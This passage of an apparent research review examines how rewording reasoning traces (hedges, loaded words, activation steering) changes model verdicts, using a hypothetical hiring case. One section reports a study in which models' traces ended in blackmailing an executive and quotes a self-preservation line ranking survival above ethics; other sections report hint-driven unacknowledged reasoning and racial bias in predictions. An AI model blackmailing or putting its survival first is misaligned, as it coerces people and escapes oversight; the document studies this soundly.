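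Seven reasoning models wrote traces for these questions, and each model then answered using the traces from every model, giving 49 combinations of trace source and answering model for each of three sets of questions. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's top choice with the most common human answer. They also measured how far the model's distribution over the options diverged from the human distribution. They then calculated how much of the variation among the 49 averages came from the trace and how much from the answering model.

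| Questions | Accuracy: trace | Accuracy: model | Divergence: trace | Divergence: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither) | 99.5% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| SNLI (the same task) | 98.6% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| αNLI (better explanation) | 99.4% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 76.9% |

With traces from the model Olmo, all seven models agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of the MNLI questions. The trace almost completely determined the top choice, but the spread over the options depended mostly on which model read the trace.

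Much of the agreement probably comes from the last line. The trace accounted for 18.4% of the variation in accuracy when the models saw only the first seven tenths of each MNLI trace, 65.2% when they saw nine tenths, and 99.5% when they saw all of it. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the explicit conclusions at the end of many traces. Von Recum and colleagues got the opposite result when they swapped models three tenths of the way through a trace. The new model still had most of the reasoning to do, and its accuracy depended on its own ability. A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters usually got 65 to 67% of problems right, whichever model had written the beginning, and the much stronger QwQ-32B got 97 to 99%.

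To measure divergence, Chen and colleagues turned the model's raw score for each option into a percentage by dividing it by the total of the scores. The usual method, called softmax, exaggerates the differences between scores. Scores of 30, 20 and 18 become 44%, 29% and 26% by their method, but softmax gives the first option more than 99.9%. Their percentages are therefore not the probabilities with which a model would actually choose each answer, though they report that softmax led to the same overall pattern.

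If a whole trace from another model has so little effect on the spread, rewording one sentence may have even less, provided the conclusion stays in place. But a paraphrase test requires removing the conclusion. The top choice is then no longer fixed, and the wording of the earlier steps can have a larger effect.

Results from mathematics probably understate how often rewording will flip a verdict. In a mathematics problem, a model can recover from a bad step by redoing the calculation. Dana's application has no calculation to redo, so a model that has drifted toward rejection may not recover. A model is also far from the decision boundary on problems it reliably solves, so a shift in log-odds that would flip a borderline applicant's verdict may change no answers in a mathematics test.

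The direction of an effect may also differ between tasks. The long rewrites usually helped Wang and Reid's models with arithmetic, but on yes-or-no questions about common sense they raised the accuracy of two models by 2.3 and 5.7 points and slightly lowered that of the other two. A researcher who wants to know how much ordinary rewording changes hiring verdicts therefore needs to test those verdicts directly.

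The finding by von Recum and colleagues about doubt seems more likely to apply, because it concerns how models continue a text rather than whether they reach the right answer. Their models continued in the paraphrase's more assertive style. If scorn behaves like doubt, rewriting the first half of Dana's trace in neutral language would also make the second half milder, and the scorn would return less often than it does after an edit to a single sentence.

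## Hedges and expressions of confidence

Deleting "perhaps" from a trace makes a claim stronger and may also remove evidence. If models hedge mostly where they are likely to be wrong, their hedges are evidence about the reasoning, and it is reasonable for a model to take them into account. So it matters whether hedges coincide with mistakes, and then whether changing them changes what a model does next.

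### Hedged steps and mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), in which Jiang, Peng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on medical exam questions. They used another model to judge individual steps from before and after the training for errors. They gave it the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and confidence. Before the training, hedged steps were 24.6 percentage points more likely than unhedged ones to contain an error. After the training, they were 23.1 points more likely to.

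A hedge is therefore a useful warning about a particular step, but the amount of hedging is a poor guide to the reliability of the whole trace. The training raised the share of steps with an error from 30.6% to 50.3%, while the overall rate of hedging barely changed.

Some of the 24-point gap may come from the judge. It was shown the correct answer, so it may have marked down suggestions of other diagnoses, which models tend to hedge. The researchers found that errors still rose after training when they hid the answer from the judge, but they didn't compare hedged steps with unhedged ones in that check.

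The gap is almost the same size in final answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. However, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a missing hedge is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Changes of approach are also associated with mistakes. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched more than a million traces for places where a model switched approaches, often after a word such as "wait". On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of traces with a switch and 32.7% of those without. Hard problems probably cause both the switches and the mistakes. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem and controlled for how randomly the model chose its words, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points. *Oops, Wait* (2026)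 and *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) also found more words like "wait" in incorrect reasoning.

When reasoning models express doubt about their work, the work is often correct. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined cases where models questioned their reasoning although no error had come to light. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts concerned reasoning that had gone wrong.

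Models can hedge after settling on an answer, so a hedge does not show that the answer is still open. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that began with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" before and after the point where a model settles on its answer. The words were about equally common before and after that point in the three models they tested, and "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent in both parts. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small map. Checking words were 3.7 times as dense after the model's preferred move had settled as before.

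### Stating the uncertainty as a fact

Deleting a hedge can remove evidence about whether an answer is wrong. The figures in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. A reader who saw the hedges could estimate the risk of error at 64% for some answers and 40% for the rest. Without the hedges, the reader's best estimate would be 44% for every answer.

A neutral version should state the uncertainty as a plain proposition where possible. "Perhaps Dana was fired, since the job lasted six weeks" could become "The job lasted six weeks, and the application does not show whether Dana was fired." This keeps both the gap in the evidence and the reason for suspicion. Without the six weeks, readers would have no reason to suspect that Dana was fired, because an application also leaves out many things that nobody suspects.

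A rewriter can replace a hedge with the reason for the doubt only when that reason is in the file. "I think the guidelines cover part-time jobs" may reflect only the model's moderate confidence in its reading of the guidelines. Changing it to "The guidelines do not say whether they cover part-time jobs" would make a different and possibly false claim. The rewriter should keep a hedge like this and record that it remains.

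When a hedge has a source, the test can compare the original with the plain proposition and with a version that only deletes the hedge, such as "Dana was fired from a job that lasted six weeks." If only the deletion changes the verdict, the model has responded to a stronger claim. If the plain proposition also changes the verdict, but a paraphrase that keeps "perhaps" or "maybe" does not, the tentative wording may have its own effect.

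### Forcing a confidence rating

Changing an expression of doubt can affect whether the model checks its work, which answer it chooses, and whether that answer is right. A model can check its work more or change many of its answers without becoming more accurate.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Theron changed the expressed confidence in a trace and kept the rest the same. Four open models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence in everything so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each trace, and matched Theron's blind check in 28 of 30 cases.

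The models' confidence ratings changed little in response to these mistakes. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the reasoning so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama and in under 2% for the other models.

Theron cut traces just after the first wrong step, set both ratings to 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. Other traces kept the model's own ratings, and some of these also had a sentence added as a positive control, which began "Wait, I think" and named the wrong step. Half of the continuations used the original instructions, and the other half added a rule that the model should re-examine earlier steps and fix any error if its second rating was below 50%. To test whether doubt harms correct reasoning, Theron also placed ratings of 95% and 10% after correct steps. The table gives the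 percentage of the 27,568 continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Extra rule | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 50% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, error named | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 21.2 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 23.0 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 89.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.6 | 16.1 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
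| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16.6 | 23.9 | 32.5 | 33.6 | 76.2 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 4.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 69.3 | 58.3 |
| Phi-4 | No | 2.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 3.5 | 24.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 |

After a wrong step, every model recovered more often with a confidence rating of 10% than with 95%. The two versions have the same format, so the added text alone can't explain the difference. Under the original instructions, the gain ranged from 3.7 points for Mistral to 22.5 for Phi-4, though the Phi-4 figure is based on only 25 traces. With the extra rule, a 10% rating worked almost as well as naming the error in every model except Mistral. But a model that rechecks under the rule is following an instruction, so the results without the rule are closer to a paraphrase test.

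After a correct step, the same doubt did harm. Let g be the gain from doubt after a wrong step and c the loss after a correct one. Doubt raises accuracy overall only if the share of doubted steps that really are wrong exceeds

c / (g + c).

For Llama without the rule, this is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For the other models it ranges from 36% to 67%. The doubts that Kim and colleagues studied were justified only 24% of the time, which would be too low in all four cases. But those doubts came from reasoning models, which may recover better from false alarms.

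Checking increased much more than accuracy did. Theron searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". With the extra rule and a rating of 10%, 92.3% of Llama's continuations contained at least one of these words, but only 32.5% reached the right answer.

Phi-4 backtracked in 20.5% of continuations even when its confidence rating was replaced with 95%, compared with 0.5% when it kept its own rating. The extra backtracking did not make it more successful. Its own ratings averaged 99.9%, so 95% was probably either a sign of doubt or out of place. A researcher who replaces a hedge should check how confident the model normally sounds at that point in a trace.

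The experiment shows that models use expressed confidence. But a rating of 10% is a claim that the step is probably wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that two wordings expressing the same confidence would have different effects.

### Adding a sentence of doubt

Kim and colleagues tested short phrases instead of percentages. They collected failed attempts at mathematics problems by two models without special reasoning training, cut each attempt at four points, and let the model continue with or without a phrase. With phrases as vague as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", the models reached the correct answer in about 15% of the failed attempts. When the cut came nine tenths of the way through, almost none recovered without a phrase. The phrase did not have to tell the model to recheck its work, and the choice of phrase made little difference.

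The experiment included only attempts that had already failed, so it couldn't measure how often doubt would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Theron's results after correct steps suggest that this would sometimes happen.

In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long stretch of extra text in the prompt made two models check themselves less. With that text still in the prompt, adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning made them check for longer and answer correctly more often.

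d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted changes in both directions. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each question, then answered again after a cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

On cryptic crossword clues, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, but one in eight answers changed between right and wrong (5,380 became right and 5,004 became wrong). Some of these changes would probably have occurred without the cue, because a model's second attempt often differs from its first. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words of doubt from the effects of the second attempt and the advice to think step by step.

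Prompted changes of mind raise accuracy, but spontaneous ones go with lower accuracy, probably because models tend to change course when they are already having difficulty with a problem. Hesitation can be a sign of a mistake and still help correct it, so researchers can't infer the effect of deleting a hedge from how often hedged traces are wrong.

### Changing a decision with one sentence

A hiring verdict has no answer key, so the more relevant measure is whether the choice changes. Okcu and colleagues measured this directly in their map task. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and at each turn it reasoned before moving left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning at 240 points, added one sentence, and forced a choice immediately. The sentence took one of three forms:

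- A challenge expressed a wish to double-check and then declared the model's second choice correct.
- A neutral sentence had a similar form but named no move.
- A supporting sentence declared the model's current first choice correct.

The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 23 of 240 cases (9.6%). The supporting sentence raised the average probability of the current choice from 0.757 to 0.989.

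The challenge was far more effective. The researchers analyzed the 201 cases in which it named a move other than the model's final move in the original run. The challenge always succeeded when the model gave that final move a probability below 0.7, and it still succeeded in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or higher.

Most of this effect probably comes from naming a move just before the forced choice. Garcia found that small models often repeat a stated answer even when all the reasoning contradicts it. The challenge also includes the claim that a second look at the map supports the other move, which would be a reason to switch if true. The effect is therefore weak evidence about hedging.

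The 9.6% is more useful as a rough measure of the effect an extra sentence can have without recommending anything. It isn't the rate for a typical point in a trace, because the researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of cases from six levels of confidence. It also doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. That would take a second neutral sentence that expresses confidence and also recommends nothing. For Dana, the pair might be "I am not sure about this assessment" and "I am sure about this assessment", each placed before a forced verdict.

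### Suppressing "wait" and "hmm"

Researchers have also suppressed expressions of hesitation as a model reasons, usually to save computation. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues almost completely prevented models from producing words on a list that included "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but", "however" and "check". The table gives accuracy before and after the ban on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

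| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The reasoning became shorter, but accuracy did not fall consistently. The AIME sets have 30 problems each and the researchers ran every problem five times, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. Accuracy fell more on some tasks with images. On one set, a model's traces became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

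The ban didn't stop models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still identified and discarded an invalid solution to an equation, but it rechecked its work less overall.

Other methods give similar results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made eight words and phrases less likely, including "hold on" and "maybe". Responses to a standard set of mathematics problems became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) similarly penalized 50 hesitation markers in compressed models, which shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy. In two controls, penalizing random tokens had almost no effect, and penalizing tokens that compression had barely affected lowered accuracy, so the result depends on which tokens are penalized.

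*DoubtLess* (2026) suggests that models can lose so much hesitation without harm because much of it comes after they have reached the correct answer. Its method, which steers a model toward brief reasoning, halved the text after the correct answer first appeared but cut the text before it by only a fifth. The words it discouraged, such as "But" and "Alternatively", were mostly those that start another round of checking after that point. Late checks can still help, though. In one problem, a further check recovered a solution that the model had wrongly excluded.

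These findings seem to conflict with those of von Recum and colleagues, whose paraphrases removed doubt and lowered accuracy. But that loss was easier to repair early in the reasoning than late, so hesitation probably matters most before the model settles on an answer. A ban throughout the trace removes some useful doubts along with many redundant ones, and the average result does not separate their effects.

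Banning words can also remove content. In a hiring trace, "but" often introduces an opposing fact, as in "Dana left out a job, but the form asks only about recent work." A model that can't write "but" or "however" may never mention the form. The verdict would then change because a reason is missing, and the researcher might attribute the change to the missing hesitation. Editing a particular hedge after the model has written the trace avoids this problem.

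Training can suppress hedges more permanently. Kim and colleagues found that 800 examples were enough to teach a model to express doubt or to stop expressing it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can also suppress hedges, and warns that a model trained this way may give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

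### Uncertainty inside the model

A hedge may reflect an internal state that influences the verdict even after the hedge is deleted. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi looked for such a state in Qwen3-4B, using 450 short stories about an object hidden in one of several containers. In 150 stories the clues settled whether the object was in a particular container, and in 300 they did not. The model could express uncertainty by writing "might" instead of "is", by answering "I don't know", or by giving a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

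When the clues were inconclusive, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of its worded answers, in 27% of cases where it could say "I don't know", and in 80% of its scores. The researchers then decomposed the model's activations into features, components that respond to particular patterns, and picked the 20 that contributed most to uncertain answers.

Suppressing these features in stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty cut the rate of uncertain wording from 99% to zero. Suppressing random features made no difference. Boosting the 20 features corrected 32 of 34 answers that had wrongly used "is". It also produced "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where the model had wrongly given a definite answer. But it changed only 1 of 241 overconfident scores, because the model was already almost certain to write a 5.

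In the stories, the researchers boosted the features only where the model had been too confident, so these success rates don't show how often the boost would create doubt about a clear answer. A separate task, with questions about probable and improbable events, gives some indication. When they boosted the same features there, some answers about probable events went from somewhat certain to somewhat uncertain, but the number of very certain answers held steady. They ran the model with its reasoning switched off, so the same features may not control hedges in a trace.

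Still, the results show that a word and a number can express confidence very differently in the same model, so Theron's findings about percentages may not carry over to "perhaps". The link between "might" and "I don't know" also suggests that a hedge and a verdict can share a cause. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found broadly similar features in a reasoning model. Removing the ones that promote hesitation, along with some related to response format, cut uses of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. Responses were about half as long, and accuracy held up on three of four sets of problems.

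Paraphrasing a hedge changes its wording but not the earlier text that made the model uncertain. If the application leaves it unclear why Dana's job ended, the model may write "perhaps" again in the next sentence, just as it can express scorn again after a scornful sentence is paraphrased.

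## Loaded, moral and emotional wording

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that replaces loaded or moral words in a model's trace with neutral ones while keeping the facts the same. The closest experiments removed whole statements from traces, moved part of a trace to a different prompt, reworded the question, or altered the model's activations.

An effect of loaded words would be harder to justify than an effect of hedges, because a word like "shamelessly" usually adds no information about Dana beyond what is in the application.

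Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instructed the model that labeled their reasoning traces to count strong words such as "selfish" and "entitled" near the start of the analysis as a sign of early commitment to a verdict. This is a sensible way to spot early commitment, but the resulting labels can't show whether the words caused the commitment.

### Removing statements about survival

Macar and colleagues removed moral claims from traces in their blackmail scenario with the email assistant. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sorted the sentences into six kinds, including plans, remarks about leverage and statements of self-preservation such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." They compared the model's decisions with and without the idea in each sentence, using runs in which the idea never came back.

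For self-preservation statements, the divergence between the two sets of decisions was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely options, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points, or less if one option was already likely. Removing plans, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and suggest the statements are closer to rationalizations than to causes.

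Removing a defiant statement that survival matters more than ethics removes both its claim and its tone. If removing both changes almost nothing, changing only the tone would probably change almost nothing either, unless the claim and tone have opposite effects.

This is the best evidence so far that strongly evaluative sentences can have little or no effect on what a model decides, but it comes from a single scenario. Every trace in the sample ended in blackmail, and the text before the removed sentence stayed in place. Once a trace has mentioned the affair and the deadline, the decision may be mostly settled before the model writes that its survival comes first. The same sentence might matter more in a trace where the model was still undecided, as it might be about Dana.

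### Slant in the choice of facts

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues kept the wording of a trace fixed and changed the prompt. They gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

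Then they removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and their effects add up.

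Part of the increase would have happened without a hint, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and any trace that argues for an answer will tend to make it more likely. A fairer comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Even so, the hint affected the text, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. Paraphrasing can't supply checks that the model never made, even if it keeps every hedge.

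For Dana, a trace could be slanted without containing a loaded word. Compare two neutral versions:

- Dana deliberately did not list a previous job. The job lasted six weeks.
- Dana deliberately did not list a previous job. The form asks only about the last five years.

If the job ended eight years ago, every sentence in both versions can be true, yet the first version encourages rejection and the second encourages an interview. Both would pass a neutral paraphrase test, because the slant comes from the choice of the second fact. To detect this kind of slant, a researcher can include another test arm that adds the omitted relevant facts to the trace.

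Hiring decisions show the same pattern. Macar and colleagues compared reasoning traces about identical résumés with names that suggested either a Black woman or a white man. They replaced names and pronouns in the traces with neutral words, grouped similar sentences, and estimated how much of the difference in interview decisions was associated with differences in which groups of sentences appeared. The estimate averaged 77.5% across eight résumés and was statistically significant for five.

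That figure comes from a regression on unedited traces, so it doesn't show that the sentences caused the decisions. It could also be too high, because if one of the groups contained sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no", the regression would attribute the decision to sentences that only announce it. Similar sentences grouped together can also share a fact, a tone or both. Still, a complaint that a candidate is too senior can be made without harsh words, and an auditor who removed only those words would leave it in the trace.

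### How gaps between applicants grow along a trace

If a slant builds up gradually, a model's judgments of two similar applicants should gradually diverge. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime, or would default on a credit card. Each person appeared in two versions that differed only in sex or race, and each model answered with and without reasoning.

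To follow the difference, the researchers cut each trace into ten equal parts and forced a yes-or-no answer after every part. The gap after k parts is

gap(k) = P(yes | version A, first k parts of A's trace) − P(yes | version B, first k parts of B's trace).

The two versions got different answers in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs without reasoning and in 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508. In the pairs where it created one, the average size of the gap grew from 0.024 without reasoning to 0.835 at the end of the trace. Usually the answer to one version stayed the same while the answer to the other moved steadily toward the opposite one.

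These numbers look alarming, but much of the pattern would appear even if sex and race had no influence. Nearly all the pairs agreed to begin with, so there were far more agreements to break than disagreements to repair. Let p be the chance that reasoning turns a "no" into a "yes", and q the chance of the reverse. If the two versions of a person changed independently, the expected number of new disagreements would be

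2p(1 − p) × (pairs that both began with "no") + 2q(1 − q) × (pairs that both began with "yes").

Pan and colleagues report that this simple model already predicts more new disagreements than repaired ones in every combination of model and task. For Qwen3-32B on the income task, it predicts about 740 new disagreements and 18 repaired ones, compared with 362 and 75 in the actual data. The actual results were less lopsided than they would have been if the changes were independent.

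The gap's growth to 0.835 is also partly a result of the selection, because those pairs were chosen for agreeing before reasoning and disagreeing afterward. The researchers switched off the models' randomness, and they argue that chance can't explain the excess of new disagreements. But replacing one word can change the rest of a trace even without randomness. The experiment had no control that changed an irrelevant detail, and the paraphrase baselines of Yang and colleagues showed how much of an apparent gender effect such a control can account for.

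The direction of new disagreements is better evidence of bias than their number. On the income task, QwQ-32B's new disagreements split almost evenly. Only the male version got a "yes" in 231 pairs, and only the female version did in 212. On the crime task, the same model predicted another offense only for the non-white version in 269 of 351 new disagreements, a more lopsided split than random divergence would produce.

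The study doesn't show what caused the bias in those 269 pairs. Each version had its own description and its own trace, so the cause could be the description, which facts the trace included, or the trace's wording. Swapping the traces between the white and non-white versions would separate the effect of the trace from that of the description. Neutral paraphrases of both traces would then separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts.

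### Emotional wording in questions

The closest thing to a complete neutral paraphrase test used questions rather than reasoning traces. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional styles, then neutralized the emotional versions with a program that never saw the originals. They also wrote unemotional paraphrases of about the same length as the emotional versions. They had eighteen models answer the original problems and all the rewritten versions.

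In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, both at 18 miles per hour, and the model has to calculate how far from home he ends up. Qwen-2.5-3B correctly answered 54 for the original, the neutralized version and the paraphrase. It answered 234, the total distance driven, for a version in a disgusted tone in which Elvis had to "slobber his way back east".

Emotional wording generally lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, whereas the unemotional paraphrases changed it by about 1 point with no consistent direction. Neutralizing the wording corrected 70% of the failures that emotional wording had caused. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since a second attempt at any set of failed problems tends to go better. Averages over all problems avoid this bias. On grade-school mathematics, the open models scored 78.6% with the original wording, 73.5% with emotional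 wording and 77.4% after neutralizing. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0%, 95.8% and 95.8%, so neutralizing did not improve its accuracy.

Some of the accuracy loss from the disgusted versions may come from vivid content that distracts from the numbers, rather than from the attitude expressed. Dokme and colleagues also tried versions with revolting details but no emotion words, and these lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Archaic and bureaucratic language did not lower accuracy.

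Emotion seems to matter much less when it is in a separate sentence. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed one emotional sentence before each question in six sets of tasks. This usually changed accuracy little, even with stronger wording, though accuracy varied more on questions about social situations. Loaded words in a trace are usually part of the claim itself, as in "shamelessly hid", which makes them more like the rewritten problems in *TEMPER*.

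Judgments about people can also shift, but not in every model. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added positive, negative or neutral distractors to posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" Negative distractors changed how often Qwen3-4B blamed the poster, compared with both the plain post and neutral distractors. Positive distractors changed how often Gemma-3-4B blamed the poster compared with the plain post, but not significantly compared with neutral distractors, so the change may be due only to the added length or text, not its positive content. Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change in how often they blamed or cleared the poster.

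None of this settles how a loaded word in a trace affects the model. When a user writes "my teacher is such a jerk", the tone gives the model new information about the user and perhaps about the teacher, and the model may reasonably respond to it. When the model itself writes "shamelessly" in its trace, the word adds no new information, and the model can still consult the original application, which is in neutral language.

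A loaded question can affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning, while an edit to a trace affects only what comes after it. Loaded wording in a trace could therefore have a smaller effect than in a question. It could also have a larger one, because the last sentences before a verdict often have an outsized influence.

Most of these experiments also measured accuracy, which emotional language can lower by distracting the model. In a hiring decision, though, disgust at the applicant could push the model directly toward one option.

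### An internal direction for approval and agreement

Some researchers have looked for an evaluative stance in a model's activations and changed it there. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. They took four steps to find what they call the Valence-Assent Axis.

1. They showed the model statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They used 134 statements from 30 topics, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

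2. They recorded the activations at the last token before the model answered. In each layer, these activations are a long list of numbers, so every statement corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions.

3. They calculated the first principal component of the points, which is the direction in which they are most spread out. They did this separately for every layer.

4. They repeated the exercise with ratings from 0 to 9 instead of a choice, and looked for the layer where the two directions matched best. This was layer 28, with a correlation of 0.761.

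At layer 28, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.892 with the model's final choice. The direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and no other component correlated above 0.3 with the choice.

The same direction also fitted judgments that had nothing to do with values. When the model judged claims about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", positions along the original direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction calculated from the alphabet task. This is why Lu and colleagues named the axis after both valence (what is good) and assent (what is true).

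Correlations can't show that the model uses the direction, so they steered it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs:

h ← h + aV

h stands for the activations in the chosen layer, V is the direction, and a sets the strength and sign of the push. Pushing along V changed the model's choices between paired words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana", so the effect was not just a general disturbance of its choices.

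Steering also changed what the model wrote before it answered. When asked whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, a steered model justified the wrong answer by falsely claiming that "i" comes before "h". On a question about frogs and toads, it made no false claim but slanted its reasoning through its choice of facts, as in the traces written under a hint. It discussed the differences between the animals when steered toward "no" and mentioned that toads belong to the same group as frogs when steered toward "yes".

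In a less restricted test, the researchers asked the model to evaluate 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth." Another model rated the stance of the reasoning and of the conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7. Both moved toward support as the steering became more positive, with a slope of 0.467 for the reasoning and 0.785 for the conclusion. The reasoning also got worse as the steering approached either extreme. At the strongest positive setting, only 36.7% of the reasoning was factually correct and consistent with the conclusion.

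A single internal state can therefore shape both a trace and the verdict that follows it. It is unclear how much of the effect on the verdict came through the text, because the model was steered while it wrote both. Some of the effect bypassed the reasoning. In the alphabet task, steering also changed the answers when the model had to answer before explaining, and on factual questions it sometimes produced sound reasoning and then an answer that contradicted it. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model, much as Macar and colleagues did with hinted reasoning, would show how the text alone affects the verdict.

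It is also unclear how the axis would affect Dana's case. Suppose the researcher pushes the model in the axis's positive direction and asks, "Should the company reject Dana?" The model should become more likely to answer "yes" if the axis represents agreement, but "no" if it represents approval of Dana. Asking the question both ways, as Huang did, would distinguish the two. Without that check, the Valence-Assent Axis is a poor measure of scorn for an applicant.

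### Moral judgments and cue words

A model might also have separate components for moral judgment, which would respond to "dishonest" but not to "careless". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for them in 14 open models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by one to three tokens. Some pairs contrasted moral and immoral conduct, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others contrasted wise and foolish conduct, good and bad manners, attractive and ugly work, or sound and unsound reasoning. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their purpose, and 227 pairs passed.

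The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a moral pair to the other and measured how much the answer changed. The ten heads this search selected in each model also affected other judgments. When the prompt included the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other evaluative pairs (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90.

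On a separate set of everyday moral scenarios, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. The heads attended to the cue word, "morally", and to the words that differed between the two versions. Individual features that had seemed to track moral content responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt.

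The models had some information about which standard applied. In 81 to 92% of prompts asking which standard a phrase involved, they gave the highest probability to the one the human raters had chosen. Removing the internal direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way. So moral verdicts rely mainly on a mechanism shared with other evaluations, with a small contribution from information specific to morality.

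Liga and colleagues used short phrases, not traces, and their edits changed the act described. Mocking a child is a different act from comforting one, so their results can't show that the heads respond to tone. They do suggest that a neutral paraphrase changes exactly the words that such heads attend to, so it's important to keep the descriptive part of each word's meaning. Cue words such as "morally" need the same care, because if the neutral version of "It was morally wrong to hide the job" drops "morally" and the control keeps it, the researcher may be measuring the effect of the cue.

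### Internal states that the wording does not show

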